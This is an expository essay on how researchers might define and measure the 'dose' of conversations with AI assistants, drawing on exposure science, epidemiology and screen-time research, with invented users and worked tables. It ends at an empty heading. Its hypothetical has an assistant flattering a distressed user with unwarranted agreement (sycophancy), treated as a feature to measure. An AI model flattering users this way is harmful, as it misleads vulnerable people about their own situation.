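# Defining and measuring the dose of an AI interaction

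## What do exposure and dose mean for a conversation with an AI?

The dose of an AI interaction measures how much contact a person has had with an AI assistant, or with a particular feature of its writing. An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers in ordinary language and can keep up a conversation for hours. Researchers study whether these conversations change how lonely people are, how well informed they are, or how easily they are misled. Each study needs a measure of dose so that researchers can relate any effect they find to an amount of contact.

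In medicine a dose is usually a weight of a drug, but other fields use the word less precisely. Rowbotham, Conte and Hawe (2019), in *Variation in the operationalisation of dose in implementation of health promotion interventions*, reviewed 130 articles on programmes such as school nutrition lessons and workplace exercise schemes. Some of the articles used "dose" for what the staff delivered, others used it for what the participants took in, and a few included the quality of the teaching. Fifteen did not explain what they had counted. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that epidemiologists have established protocols for air pollution, nutrition, tobacco and social media, but none for AI. They also warn that the single label "AI exposure" can hide very different experiences.

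### Two users with the same number of minutes

Two invented users each spend 210 minutes with an assistant in one week. User A is a programmer who spends 30 minutes every day pasting in error messages and copying out the fixes. User B doesn't use the assistant from Monday to Saturday. On Sunday his partner leaves him, and he spends three and a half hours that night typing about it.

A and B had the same dose if we measure total time. If we count days of use, A had seven times as much as B. If we count minutes spent on a personal crisis, B had 210 and A had none. Timing matters even when the total is the same, as one tablet a day for a week is not the same treatment as seven tablets on Sunday night. A and B differed in what they talked about as well as in timing.

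### The basic terms

An *exposure* is contact between a user and a specified feature of an AI interaction during a stated period. The feature and the period both affect who counts as exposed. A and B both used an assistant this week, but only B received advice about a relationship, and he didn't use an assistant at all the week before. This definition follows the one that exposure scientists use for chemicals. *Adoption of an official ISEA glossary* (Zartarian, Bahadori and McKone, 2004) defines exposure as contact between an agent and a target. In the glossary's terms, B's night is an acute exposure, which lasts less than a day or so, and A's habit is a chronic exposure if she keeps it up for months.

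A *dose* is a number that summarises an exposure, such as 210 minutes, 40 messages, or a third of all replies. Zartarian and colleagues use the word differently, for the amount of the agent that enters the body. The nearest equivalent in a conversation is the *received dose*, the part of the exposure that the user actually read, heard or attended to. A scrolls past four paragraphs of explanation to reach the code, so her received dose is much smaller than the text on her screen. B reads every line. In research on digital health programmes, *The Measurement of Dose and Response for Smoking Behavior Change Interventions* similarly distinguishes the intended dose, which the designers planned, from the enacted dose, the portion that the participant completes.

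AI researchers do not all use "exposure" and "dose" in the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) uses "exposure" for whether people talked with a model once or over four weeks, and "dose" for how strongly the researchers had pushed the model towards seeking a relationship, rather than for the number of minutes people spent talking with it.

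The *outcome* is what the researcher measures afterwards to see whether anything changed, such as B's distress a month later or A's ability to debug without help. A *dose-response curve* shows how the outcome changes as the dose rises. The CDC, the US public health agency, reserves "dose-response" in its *Glossary* for associations that keep rising or keep falling. That is too narrow for conversations with an AI, where Parikh and colleagues think the curve may well bend, with benefits at moderate levels of use and harms at the extremes. Half an hour of typing might settle B enough to sleep, but another three hours might keep him up going over the same argument.

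A *confounder* influences both the dose and the outcome and so distorts the association between them. B's breakup is a confounder because it sent him to the assistant and also made him miserable. If a researcher sees long late-night conversations alongside high distress, the breakup may have caused both.

An *effect modifier* changes how strongly a given dose acts. In an example from Oregon State University's *Glossary*, yoga prevents knee injuries in women but not in men, so sex is the modifier. For B, the modifier might be whether he has friends he could have phoned. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that gently objects to a user's plan. A young user who has had 800 interactions with it as a research tool takes the objection as a helpful reality check. A lonely older user who is new to companion chatbots and has had 80 interactions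 probably takes it as a rejection. A characteristic can be both a confounder and a modifier. Loneliness, for example, may lead people to talk longer and may also strengthen the effect of each hour of talk. A researcher adjusts for confounding but has to report separate results for users with different levels of a modifier.

The *comparison condition* is what the exposure is compared with. If B had not opened the assistant, he might have phoned his sister, read advice columns or lain awake. The assistant could be better than one of these and worse than another, so a study must state which comparison it makes. Igelström, Kopasker and colleagues (2024) put this requirement as a question in *Estimating the causal effects of income on health*: "the effect of what, compared to what?"

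In a *randomised trial* chance decides who gets which exposure. Nobody can randomise a breakup, but a researcher could recruit 200 people in the week after one and toss a coin for each: heads, an evening with the assistant; tails, an evening with a blank diary. As Hernán and Robins (2024) explain in *Causal Inference*, randomisation spreads the other predictors of the outcome evenly across the groups, apart from bad luck, including predictors that nobody thought to measure. What the researcher sets is the *assigned dose*. The conversation that follows is partly the participant's own making, as Fresh and Shin (2026) stress in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*

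### Six candidate definitions

Researchers could count at least six things as the dose. For A and B they come out as follows.

| Candidate | What a researcher would count | A's week | B's week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Minutes, messages, sessions or days | 210 minutes over seven days | 210 minutes in one night |
| Topic | Share of the conversation on a given subject | All programming | All about the breakup |
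| Emotional state | Messages in which the user shows distress, anger or relief | A few, over stubborn bugs | Nearly all |
| Agreement | Replies that side with the user or praise them | Some, about code that then runs or fails | Many, about a quarrel with one side missing |
| Persuasion attempts | Replies that try to change a belief or an action | A push to switch to another software library | Repeated advice not to call the ex-partner |
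| Role in the user's life | What the assistant is to the person: tool, tutor, confidant, companion | Tool | Confidant, for one night at least |

The first row includes several possible measures. *User experience and real-world implementation of a peer-integrated digital health intervention* distinguishes the total length of use, how often people use the system, and the length of each session, and leaves open which to use. Fabes and colleagues want a dose to cover frequency, duration, intensity and how use is spread over time, because a count of interactions alone doesn't distinguish a binge from a habit.

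Agreement and persuasion can instead be measured by counting events, as speech therapists do. *Maximising the benefits of intervention research for children and young people* defines a dose in language therapy as the number of properly delivered teaching episodes in one session. Therapists record the frequency of sessions and the length of the whole programme separately. A short session with many episodes is therefore a larger dose than a long session with few. For B, a researcher would count the replies that told him he was in the right, whether they came over ten minutes or three hours. Some of those replies may have been fair. The concern is *sycophancy*, meaning agreement, praise or validation that the merits do not warrant, and a researcher needs some view of the merits to count it. That is harder for B's quarrel, where the researcher has only his account, than for A's code, which can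 be tested by running it.

The last row, role, describes a relationship that may take months to form, while every row above it describes a property of a stretch of text or time. Parikh and colleagues list a similar idea, "dependency" (the degree to which a person relies on AI), as a dimension of exposure alongside access, choice of tools, intensity and purpose.

### Five tests

An exposure has no single effect if it can happen in ways that lead to different outcomes. Hernán and Robins imagine a man who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains it by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49. If he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" therefore has no single value for him. The same is true of "the effect of 210 minutes with an assistant", as A and B show. The solution is to specify the exposure in more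 detail. For exercise, Hernán and Robins would want duration, frequency, intensity, type and what the person would otherwise have done with the time, and all five also apply to chatbot use. They don't require details that experts agree make no difference, such as whether a jogger runs clockwise round the park. There is not yet much expertise on conversations with AI, so it is harder to know which details can be left out.

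*Can anyone measure it?* A server can log minutes. Emotional state requires judgement, today usually by a classifier, which is a program (often a language model with written instructions) that labels each message or conversation. Classifiers make errors, so someone has to check how many. Measurement also depends on who has the text. Parikh and colleagues note that the companies keep usage records to themselves, and that people misjudge their own digital habits when they report them.

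*Can an experimenter assign it?* An experimenter can easily instruct a model to agree more, but can't assign someone to be heartbroken. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object to requiring that every cause correspond to a well-specified intervention. They argue that this rule would exclude obesity, high blood pressure and inherited cancer genes as causes, and leave epidemiologists studying only interventions. The objection is strong here, since being in distress at midnight may be what makes a conversation matter. A candidate that fails this test may therefore still be a cause, but the evidence for it has to come from observation, without randomization to protect against confounding.

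*Does it predict an effect?* People with higher doses should differ afterwards from people with lower doses by more than we would expect from their earlier circumstances. A complex measure should also predict better than a simple one. For example, counting every flattering reply is only worth the effort if it predicts B's distress better than time spent does.

A measure of dose should be separate from the outcome it is used to predict. Rowbotham and colleagues found an evaluation of a lifestyle programme that defined the dose received partly as participants' satisfaction with it. Such a study would almost certainly find that participants who received a higher dose were happier. In AI research, this problem mostly affects measures of the assistant's role. If a researcher measures "companionship" by asking users how attached they feel, and then reports that companionship predicts attachment,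 the result follows from how companionship was measured.

### One dataset, three answers

An invented dataset shows how much the choice matters. It has 400 people in four groups of 100. People in the first two groups behave like A and B. People in group C use the assistant for code for ten minutes a day. People in group D have each been through a breakup and talked to the assistant about it once, for 70 minutes. The last column gives the average change in a distress score over a month, where a positive number means more distress.

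| Group | Minutes a week | Days of use | Minutes on the breakup | Change in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 210 | 7 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 210 | 1 | 210 | +2 |
| C | 70 | 7 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 70 | 1 | 70 | +1 |

Three researchers can calculate correctly from the same data and reach different conclusions because they measure dose differently. One who counts minutes compares A and B with C and D, finds an average change of zero in both pairs, and reports no effect. A second, who counts days, compares A and C, who improved by 1.5 points on average, with B and D, who got worse by 1.5, so frequent use looks harmless or perhaps even beneficial. A third, who counts minutes spent on the breakup, finds that the change in distress rises with the dose, from −1.5 at zero minutes to +1 at 70 and +2 at 210, and reports harm.

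If a fifth group of 100 people went through a breakup but never opened an assistant, and their distress rose by 3, conversation would no longer look harmful. Among people with a breakup, distress would rise least after 70 minutes of conversation (+1), compared with +2 after 210 minutes and +3 with none. Even this pattern may be misleading, because people with the worst breakups probably talk to the assistant longest. Only a trial that assigned the length of the conversation could rule this out.

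Research on money and health has a similar problem. Igelström and colleagues describe a literature on "the effect of income" in which one study uses the word to mean wages and another to mean what a household has left after tax and rent, so the estimates differ partly because the studies answer different questions. They add that the available data, rather than a deliberate choice, often determine which measure a researcher uses. For AI assistants, the easiest data to collect are timestamps. In the invented dataset, an analyst using timestamps would conclude "no effect" or "harmless", depending on whether they added up the minutes or the days.

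## How does exposure science define a dose, and does the definition fit?

Exposure scientists study how people come into contact with chemicals, radiation and other agents, and how much of each agent ends up in the body. They often face the problem that A and B pose, since one factory worker may breathe a little solvent every day and another may breathe a lot in a single accident. The National Research Council's *Exposure Science in the 21st Century* (2012) describes more than two decades of inconsistent use of "exposure" and "dose". But the field does have a standard account of the steps between a source and a harm, and a standard way of adding up contact over time.

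### From the source to the body

The *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describe how a contaminant travels from its source, through air, water, food or dust, to the person it touches. In an old house the source may be lead paint. The paint crumbles into dust, a child gets the dust on her hands and puts them in her mouth, and some of the lead passes through her gut into her blood and on to her brain.

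EPA has a separate name for the amount at each stage inside the person. The *potential dose* is what the child swallows. The *applied dose* is the part that reaches the gut wall in a form the body can absorb. The *internal dose* is the part that gets into the blood, and the *biologically effective dose* is the part that reaches the organ where the harm occurs. The table pairs invented amounts of lead with rough equivalents for B's night with the assistant.

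| Stage | Lead in house dust | Agreement in B's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Old paint | The model and its settings |
| Potential dose | 100 micrograms swallowed | 10,000 words on the screen |
| Applied dose | 60 micrograms at the gut wall | 9,000 words that he reads |
| Internal dose | 30 micrograms in the blood | The reassurance that he accepts |
| Biologically effective dose | 1 microgram in the brain | Whatever changes how he feels or acts |

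The received dose corresponds roughly to the applied dose. The comparison gets difficult below that row. Toxicologists can measure the lead in a child's blood separately from her later test scores. The closest equivalent for B is asking him whether he came to believe he was in the right, but his answer measures an effect of the conversation at least as much as a dose. A researcher who wants to keep dose and outcome separate has to limit the dose to what B read.

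This is a real loss, because the National Research Council considers measurements near the target organ the most useful for studying effects. It considers measurements near the source the most useful for controlling emissions. A transcript is a measurement near the source. A company can use it to see exactly what its model wrote and to change the model, but it doesn't show how much B read or believed.

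The field's official glossary, by Zartarian and colleagues, defines an agent as a chemical, biological or physical entity. Taken literally, that doesn't cover a flattering sentence, which works through its meaning. But the glossary also has a wider term, "stressor", for any entity, stimulus or condition that can alter an organism's normal functions, and its examples include a lack of food. An assistant's reply is at least a stimulus, so it could count as a stressor. The National Research Council offers a precedent for measuring it. The council uses "intensity" instead of "concentration" because researchers cannot easily measure some stressors, such as extreme heat, as concentrations.

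### Adding up contact over time

Suppose a researcher wants to know the dose of agreement that A and B received. She could define the intensity of a stretch of conversation as the share of the assistant's replies that side with the user or praise them. Over the week, that share averages 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

Zartarian and colleagues define *time-integrated exposure* as the integral of the instantaneous exposures over the whole period:

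D = ∫ c(t) dt

Here c(t) is the concentration, or in this case the intensity, at time t. If the intensity is constant, the integral is intensity multiplied by minutes, so A's dose is 0.2 × 210 = 42 and B's is 0.8 × 210 = 168. The unit is an awkward "agreement-minute", like the "ppm-years" (parts per million multiplied by years) in which epidemiologists report exposure to benzene. Epidemiologists usually call this total the *cumulative* exposure, but EPA uses the same phrase for combined contact with several different agents. From here on, a cumulative dose is intensity added up over time.

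The other summaries depend on how the intensity varied. Suppose A's half-hour sessions have an intensity of 0.15 on six days and 0.5 on Thursday, when the assistant praises a program that finally works. During B's night, the intensity is 0.6 for the first hour, 0.85 for the next two and 1.0 for the last half-hour, when every reply takes his side.

| Summary | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
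| Cumulative dose | Intensity × minutes, added up | 42 | 168 |
| Average over the week | Cumulative dose ÷ 10,080 minutes | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Average during contact | Cumulative dose ÷ 210 minutes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Peak | Intensity of the highest half-hour | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Time above a threshold | Minutes at an intensity above 0.7 | 0 | 150 |
| Lagged dose | Cumulative dose without the week's last 48 hours | 33 | 0 |

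The glossary's *time-averaged exposure* is the second row, because its exposure duration includes the gaps between contacts. Contact for ten minutes a day on 300 days of a year counts as a duration of one year. The third row instead shows how agreeable the assistant was while the person was using it. If B had gone to bed after the first hour, his cumulative dose would have been 36, below A's 42, though the assistant would still have agreed with him three times as often as it agreed with her.

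### What each summary assumes

Every row of the table depends on a guess about how agreement affects people. Using the cumulative dose means assuming that intensity and time are interchangeable and that the effects don't wear off. By this measure, A's dose matches B's after four weeks of ordinary debugging, since 840 minutes at an intensity of 0.2 also gives 168. That might be right if agreement slowly raises a person's confidence in their own judgement. It is hard to believe if the danger is that B will send a message at one in the morning that he can't take back. To measure that risk, a researcher would want the peak intensity or the time spent above some threshold.

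A lag is appropriate when an effect takes time to appear. Epidemiologists who study cancer often ignore the most recent years of exposure, because last month's fumes can't have caused a tumour diagnosed today. *Peak Exposures in Epidemiologic Studies and Cancer Risks* (Checkoway, Lees and colleagues, 2019) assumes a delay of two to ten years for cancers of the blood and lymph system and at least fifteen years for solid tumours. Nobody knows the equivalent delay for a conversation. With a 48-hour lag, A's dose at the end of the week is 33 and B's is zero. If only the last 24 hours count, because the effect is a mood that fades overnight, A's dose is 4.5 and B's is 168.

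The choice of dose measure matters for benefits too. The benefits of practicing a foreign language probably build up over many sessions, so a cumulative dose makes sense. But a single sentence that persuades someone to see a doctor about a lump may be the only benefit that person ever gets from an assistant, and averaging it over a year of recipe requests would hide it. *Understanding Training Load as Exposure and Dose*, which applies the same vocabulary to athletes, also separates effects that begin above a threshold from effects that depend on the total dose.

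The choice of exposure summary has changed the findings of studies. *Mortality from lymphohematopoietic malignancies among workers in formaldehyde industries* (2009) followed 25,619 people at ten plants for a median of 42 years. Workers with the highest peak exposures, at least 4 parts per million, were 37% more likely to die of a cancer of the blood or lymph system than workers whose peaks stayed below 2. The study found little evidence of an association with average or cumulative exposure. The paper acknowledges that the pattern could be due to chance, and testing several summaries makes a chance finding more likely.

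The definition of a peak also mattered. Checkoway and colleagues explain that the original analysis defined a peak as a short burst above the average for that job. Checkoway also led a reanalysis that defined it as at least a month in a job with weekly or daily bursts of 2 parts per million or more. In the reanalysis, the association with myeloid leukaemia weakened, and there was none with the acute form of the disease. Definitions vary even more among studies of benzene. One counted days with 15-minute bursts above 100 parts per million, while others classified workers by whether they had spent a year in a job with weekly bursts above 3. Virji and Kurth (2021) reviewed the field in *Peak Inhalation Exposure Metrics Used in Occupational Epidemiologic and Exposure Studies* and found no consensus on a definition.

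For conversations, the measured peak would depend almost entirely on the length of the window. If the window is a single reply, anyone whose assistant has ever agreed with them has a peak of 1.0, so A and B have the same peak. With a half-hour window, their peaks differ by a factor of two. A researcher should fix the window before seeing the outcomes and be able to explain why that length fits the suspected mechanism.

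### Ambient and personal exposure to AI

Parikh and colleagues have made the fullest attempt so far to apply this framework to AI. They start from air pollution research, which distinguishes *ambient exposure*, the concentration in the air that a whole city shares, from *personal exposure*, what one resident takes in, which depends on where she goes and how she lives. For AI, personal exposure is direct and voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure is what algorithms do to people whether or not they use AI themselves, by ranking their search results, judging their insurance claims or setting their place in an emergency department's queue.

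A non-user can therefore still be exposed. If B asks the assistant to draft a message and sends it to his ex-partner, she reads the model's words even if she has never used the assistant. This complicates any study that compares users with non-users. It also violates a standard assumption of causal analysis, that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome.

Conversations with an AI model and search rankings call for different measurements of exposure. The National Research Council describes the *intake fraction* as the share of what a source emits that people take in. It is about one in a million for a remote power plant and close to one for a cigarette that someone is smoking. A conversation is much closer to the cigarette, because the model writes each reply for one reader. A researcher can therefore learn a good deal about a person's exposure from what the model wrote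 to them, but can learn little about what any one person saw from the output of a search-ranking algorithm.

Parikh and colleagues describe personal exposure along five dimensions: access, choice of tools, intensity, purpose and dependency. Access includes technical ability as well as connections and devices. Intensity includes whether use is rising or falling, and dependency includes how acceptable the person's reliance on AI is in their surroundings.

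A survey of 1,163 US adults illustrates the scheme. Intensity of use rose with education. Among people without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Purpose varied by race and ethnicity. About 30% of Black adults used AI for health, compared with 16% of White and 9% of Hispanic adults, though the subgroups were small. Overall use is therefore a poor guide to who uses AI for health, which supports measuring purpose separately from time.

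The five dimensions don't together define a dose, and Parikh and colleagues give no formula for combining them. Access is a precondition of exposure, and dependency may be a result of it. Only intensity and purpose clearly describe the contact itself. Parikh and colleagues use "intensity" to mean amount of use, whereas in the calculations above it meant how strongly a feature was present.

### Four roles, and a study of teenagers

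Parikh and colleagues also distinguish four roles that AI can play in a causal explanation. It is an *exposure* when a teenager's daily use of a companion chatbot affects her mood. It is a *confounder* when an algorithm shapes both what people see on social media and how they fare afterwards. It is a *mediator* if people with higher incomes buy better AI tools, get better health information from them, and make better decisions as a result. It is an *effect modifier* if good decision support makes a doctor's inexperience less harmful to patients. Parikh and colleagues call the last two roles hypotheses that still lack direct evidence.

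The role determines how a researcher should treat the dose in an analysis. To study whether AI use causes depression, a researcher needs to adjust for income. But a researcher studying the total effect of income on health should not adjust for AI use, because that would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

Their worked example is a study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in people aged 13 to 17. The researchers would recruit teenagers with no previous diagnosis, then track their use for 12 months through self-reports and phone logs. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, shown by a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. The analysis would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships.

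Parikh and colleagues foresee several difficulties. Teenagers who are already prone to depression may seek out chatbots. Chatbot use may replace sleep or time with friends, and that loss may cause the harm. The chatbot will also change during the year.

Another difficulty is that this design defines exposure only as "chatbot use". This leaves out purpose, one of the five dimensions, so half an hour practising French verbs counts the same as half an hour discussing whether anyone likes you. The study's result would depend partly on how many of the teenagers were using chatbots to learn French.

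### Where a conversation differs from a pollutant

A microgram of lead is the same substance in every child, but a model writes new text for each user. Parikh and colleagues conclude that daily use of a given chatbot is a different treatment for every person. Air pollution researchers have a milder version of this problem. They define fine particles by size, so the category includes soot, salt and metal. Researchers studying conversations can similarly define the agent as a feature of the text, such as agreement, rather than as the chatbot. Two people can then receive comparable doses of agreement from entirely different texts, provided that the other differences between the texts have little effect on the outcome. Researchers have to test that condition for each feature.

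The user also helps to produce the exposure. The National Research Council includes feedback in its account, for instance when illness changes a person's behaviour and therefore their exposure. An asthmatic who stays indoors on a smoggy day reduces her own dose but has no effect on the smog. B, however, changes the replies themselves, because after an hour of sympathy he describes the quarrel more one-sidedly, and the assistant then has even less reason to disagree. The rise from 0.6 to 1.0 comes partly from the model and partly from him. His dose of 168 in that sense also measures B, and a high dose may be an early sign of the distress it is supposed to predict.

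A chatbot can also change during a study. A company can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the interface, whereas the formaldehyde in a factory was the same molecule in 1965 and 2004, which is why a 42-year follow-up made sense. Suppose an update raises the rate of agreement in A's sessions from 0.2 to 0.4. She still spends 210 minutes a week on her code, but her weekly dose rises from 42 to 84. A study that counts minutes would record no change in exposure, and one that follows her for a year would average two or more different exposures and report them as one. A new version therefore counts as a new exposure unless someone has checked that the relevant feature stayed the same.

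Updates have the advantage that their timing doesn't depend on events in any one user's life, such as a breakup, because they reach millions of people at once. Parikh and colleagues suggest using updates and new regulations as natural experiments. The comparison is cleanest when an update alters only one feature and people don't change how much they use the product in response. Neither condition is guaranteed. For example, people may open an assistant more often after an update makes it more agreeable.

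Finally, the effect may be good. Exposure science accommodates this better than the comparison with pollution suggests. The National Research Council includes promoting contact with beneficial stressors among the field's goals, and Zartarian and colleagues point to worked examples of their glossary that involve tomatoes and a vitamin pill. The problem is that a single total doesn't distinguish helpful exposure from harmful exposure. If the AI calms B in the first hour and talks him into a furious message in the last half-hour, the cumulative dose combines 36 agreement-minutes that helped with 30 that hurt. To tell them apart, the researcher has to keep the order of events, or count warranted and unwarranted agreement separately.

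Parikh and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that the pollution analogy could make ordinary use look like a disease. They also note that ambient and personal exposure overlap, as when someone chooses to read health articles that an algorithm has selected, and that the right instruments for measuring exposure don't yet exist.

### What conversation research can keep

The time profile, a record of how strong the exposure was at each moment, is the most useful idea to borrow from exposure science. For a conversation, this means storing the time of every reply, the model version, the features coded from the text and some evidence of whether the user read the reply. Researchers can then calculate any measure in the table above and recalculate it when there is a better theory of the mechanism, which they can't do if they stored only weekly minutes.

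The formula's multiplication applies less widely. It works for agreement because the intensity is a share of replies, which has a true zero, so 0.8 is four times 0.2. Many other features are measured as ratings. Suppose a classifier scores warmth from 1 to 5. One user spends 100 minutes at a warmth of 2 and another spends 60 minutes at a warmth of 3, which gives doses of 200 and 180. If the researcher had numbered the same five levels from 0 to 4, the doses would be 100 and 120, and the order would reverse. For such ratings, reporting the minutes spent at each level is safer, because those minutes don't depend on how the levels are numbered.

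## What did media research learn from measuring screen time?

Media researchers have long relied on people's memory to measure what they see and hear. In March 1930, a group of American advertisers began a telephone survey that asked people to list what they had heard on the radio the day before. Most research on *screen time*, the hours a person spends with a phone, computer or television, still relies on memory. Neijens, Araujo and colleagues, in *Measuring Exposure and Attention to Media and Communication*, cite a review of 94 studies of social media and well-being, about 82% of which asked participants to recall their own use. The field has therefore had a long time to learn the problems with reducing media use to hours and asking people to report the number.

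### Four meanings of "exposure"

Media researchers have never agreed on what counts as exposure. Some definitions require only that a person was near a message, while others include the thoughts and feelings it prompted. It helps to separate exposure into four stages. A message is *available* if the person could have come across it. *Contact* happens when the message is in front of their open eyes or within earshot, which advertisers call an "opportunity to see". *Attention* is the mental effort the person puts into the message, and *processing* is working out what it means and connecting it with what they already know.

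Suppose the assistant writes six paragraphs about a bug for A. All six are available to her. She scrolls through four, reads two of those properly, and thinks hard about the one that mentions her own file. Her exposure is six paragraphs, four, two or one, depending on the definition.

Broadcasters sell airtime by audience size, so they mainly needed to count contact. Researchers who study effects have often measured attention as well, because contact and attention together explain effects better than contact alone. But people pay attention to what already interests them, so if viewers who follow political news closely know more about politics, they may have known more before they watched.

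The communication researcher Michael Slater pointed out that people can report only the messages they remember, and they mostly remember the ones they paid attention to. A survey therefore misses messages that people barely noticed, and the exposure it does record partly reflects their interest. Researchers can detect more of the barely noticed messages by showing people a message and asking whether they recognise it. However, Neijens and colleagues report that typically between 7% and 16% of respondents also claim to recognise messages that never ran.

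The same would happen with an assistant. If a researcher asks B a month later how often the assistant took his side, B will count the replies he remembers. Those may well be the replies that affected him, in which case his answer mixes the dose with the outcome.

### How researchers test a measure

A measure is *reliable* if it gives the same result twice when nothing has changed, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that adds ten kilos every morning is reliable but not valid. Researchers can test validity by checking whether a measure agrees with another measure of the same thing, whether it predicts what it should in theory, and whether it is unrelated to things it shouldn't be related to. Survey questions about media use are moderately reliable, with a meta-analysis of 33 panel studies putting their reliability at 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement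 with other measures is weaker.

The alternatives to a survey have their own weaknesses.

| Method | What the researcher learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey about a past or typical week | Contact that the person remembers | Forgetting and guesswork |
| Daily diary | Media use through the day | Some forgetting, and slow to code |
| Prompts on a phone, several times a day | Use at that moment or in the last hour | Interrupts people, who miss about a fifth of the prompts |
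| Device or server log | When an app was open, and for how long | May count background activity as use |
| Thinking aloud | What the person makes of the content | Talking may disrupt the reading, and samples are small |

Eye tracking can also detect attention too slight to leave a memory. A log records only contact, so a researcher has to infer attention from it.

### How wrong are people about their own use?

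Prior (2009), in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*, checked a standard survey question against Nielsen's television ratings. Throughout 2000, the National Annenberg Election Survey asked Americans how many of the past seven days they had watched the national network news. Prior used the answers to estimate the daily audience. For most of the year, his estimates ranged from 85 to 110 million viewers, while Nielsen's figures, based on meters on television sets in about 5,000 households, ranged from 30 to 35 million.

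The exaggeration varied with age, so researchers could not correct for it by dividing everyone's answer by three. About 35% of people aged 18 to 34 claimed to watch on a given day, while Nielsen found fewer than 5%, so this group overstated its viewing by a factor of more than eight. People aged 55 and over overstated theirs by a factor of two. Dividing by these factors gives about 0.6 newscasts that week for a young respondent who reports five days and 1.5 for an older one who reports three, so the survey ranks the two in the wrong order.

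Nielsen's meters had errors too, because household members had to press a button to sign in. But in one-person households, where no sign-in was needed, the survey figure was still 2.6 times too high. Prior thinks people couldn't recall every occasion and relied on a rule of thumb, such as "I'm interested in politics, so I must watch a lot of news." He doubts they were trying to look good. Vraga et al. (2020), in *Who Is Exposed to News*, compared people's reports of the news stories they had selected with records of what they did, and the two measures produced different profiles of the audience.

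Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital …*, looked for every study that had measured digital media use with both logs and self-reports, most of them about phones. They collected 106 effect sizes. Sixty-six of these, from 44 studies, compared how much people said they used a device or service with their logged use. The average correlation was 0.38, so differences in logged use account for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the differences in reported use. The other 40 effect sizes compared logged use with answers to questionnaires about "problematic" use, such as feeling unable to stop, and the average correlation was only 0.25.

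The errors had no consistent direction. Among 49 comparisons of average use, the self-report was too high in 23, too low in 23, and within 5% of the log in three. Neijens and colleagues conclude from their reading of the literature that self-reports generally run higher than logs. The pooled estimate from Parry and colleagues also puts self-reports 21% above logs, but its confidence interval runs from 6% below to 54% above. Researchers therefore have no standard correction to apply to a new survey of screen time, or to one of AI assistant use.

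### When the error depends on the outcome

A correlation of 0.38 would be tolerable if the errors were random. Suppose that each person's report is their true use plus an error unrelated to anything else. The estimated effect then shrinks by a known factor:

estimated slope = true slope × V(true use) ÷ [V(true use) + V(error)]

V stands for variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs between people. If the errors vary as much as true use does, the factor is one half, so a real rise of 2 points of distress per hour is estimated as 1 point. The researcher underestimates the effect but gets its direction right. If there is no effect, the expected estimate is zero.

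When errors in self-reported use are related to the outcome, they can create a false association. In a hypothetical study, 200 people all spend exactly 60 minutes a day with an assistant. Half are lonely and guess 90 minutes because they dwell on how they spend their evenings. The other half guess 45. A researcher who trusts these answers will report that lonely people use assistants twice as much. Recruiting 20,000 people would make the false result look more certain.

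Something like this may be happening in real surveys. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which the size of the error depended on how much people used the medium, and one in which it was directly related to their well-being. They think the error is probably systematic but say the question needs more research. Prior draws the same lesson from the news data, where an apparent effect of watching the news could really be an effect of age.

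Neijens and colleagues, however, describe a study of 159 adolescents whose reports of time on social media matched their phone logs poorly but predicted self-esteem, well-being and closeness to friends about as well as the logs did. The errors may have done little harm, but the result would look the same if neither measure had much to do with well-being. Self-reports can also predict well-being simply because unhappy people describe their habits differently.

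Even with good measurements, researchers have to choose which questions make up "technology use", which make up "well-being", and which confounders to adjust for. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined how much these choices matter by running a very large number of defensible analyses on three large surveys covering 355,358 adolescents, a method called specification curve analysis. The association between technology use and well-being was negative but small, explaining at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. They warned that in datasets of this size, the freedom to choose an analysis lets tiny associations pass as significant findings and helps explain why published studies conflict. The invented dataset of breakups and programmers had the same problem on a small scale, because the conclusion changed with each of the three definitions of dose.

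### From the device to the single message

An hour of screen time can be spent watching live streams, posting videos, playing games or selling a bicycle. Communication researchers Adrian Meier and Leonard Reinecke responded by sorting measures of media use into levels. The first four levels in the table describe the channel, and the last two describe the communication that passes through it. The right-hand column adds equivalents for an AI assistant.

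| Level | Social media and messaging | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Smartphone, tablet | Phone, laptop |
| Type of application | Social network, email | Chatbot |
| Branded app | Facebook | ChatGPT |
| Feature | Status update, chat | Voice mode, memory of earlier chats |
| Interaction | One-to-one or one-to-many, active or passive | One-to-one, with the user writing every other message |
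| Message | Topic, positive or negative tone | A reply about a breakup that takes the user's side |

A and B could be identical on the first five levels, with the same laptop, app and text box, and differ only in their messages. A study that records "ChatGPT, 210 minutes" goes no further than the third level. Because companies update their models, studies of assistants also need a level for the model version, which Meier and Reinecke had no reason to include.

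Survey questions about specific kinds of content are harder to answer than questions about total screen time. A teenager who has to report hours of violent television must remember what she watched, judge which parts were violent, and add up only those. In a panel of 165 children aged 8 to 11, questions about specific content, such as the websites with the most advertisements, did little better than questions about broader categories.

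To avoid overloading people's memories, researchers often use *linkage*. They ask people which newspapers or programmes they followed, separately code what those outlets published, and combine the two. If a bulletin ran three crime stories a night and someone watched it on four evenings, she gets a score of 12. The method assumes she watched the whole bulletin each time. It also depends on everyone in the audience getting the same content, so it can't work for assistants, which write something different for each user.

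### What ChatGPT users report and what their logs contain

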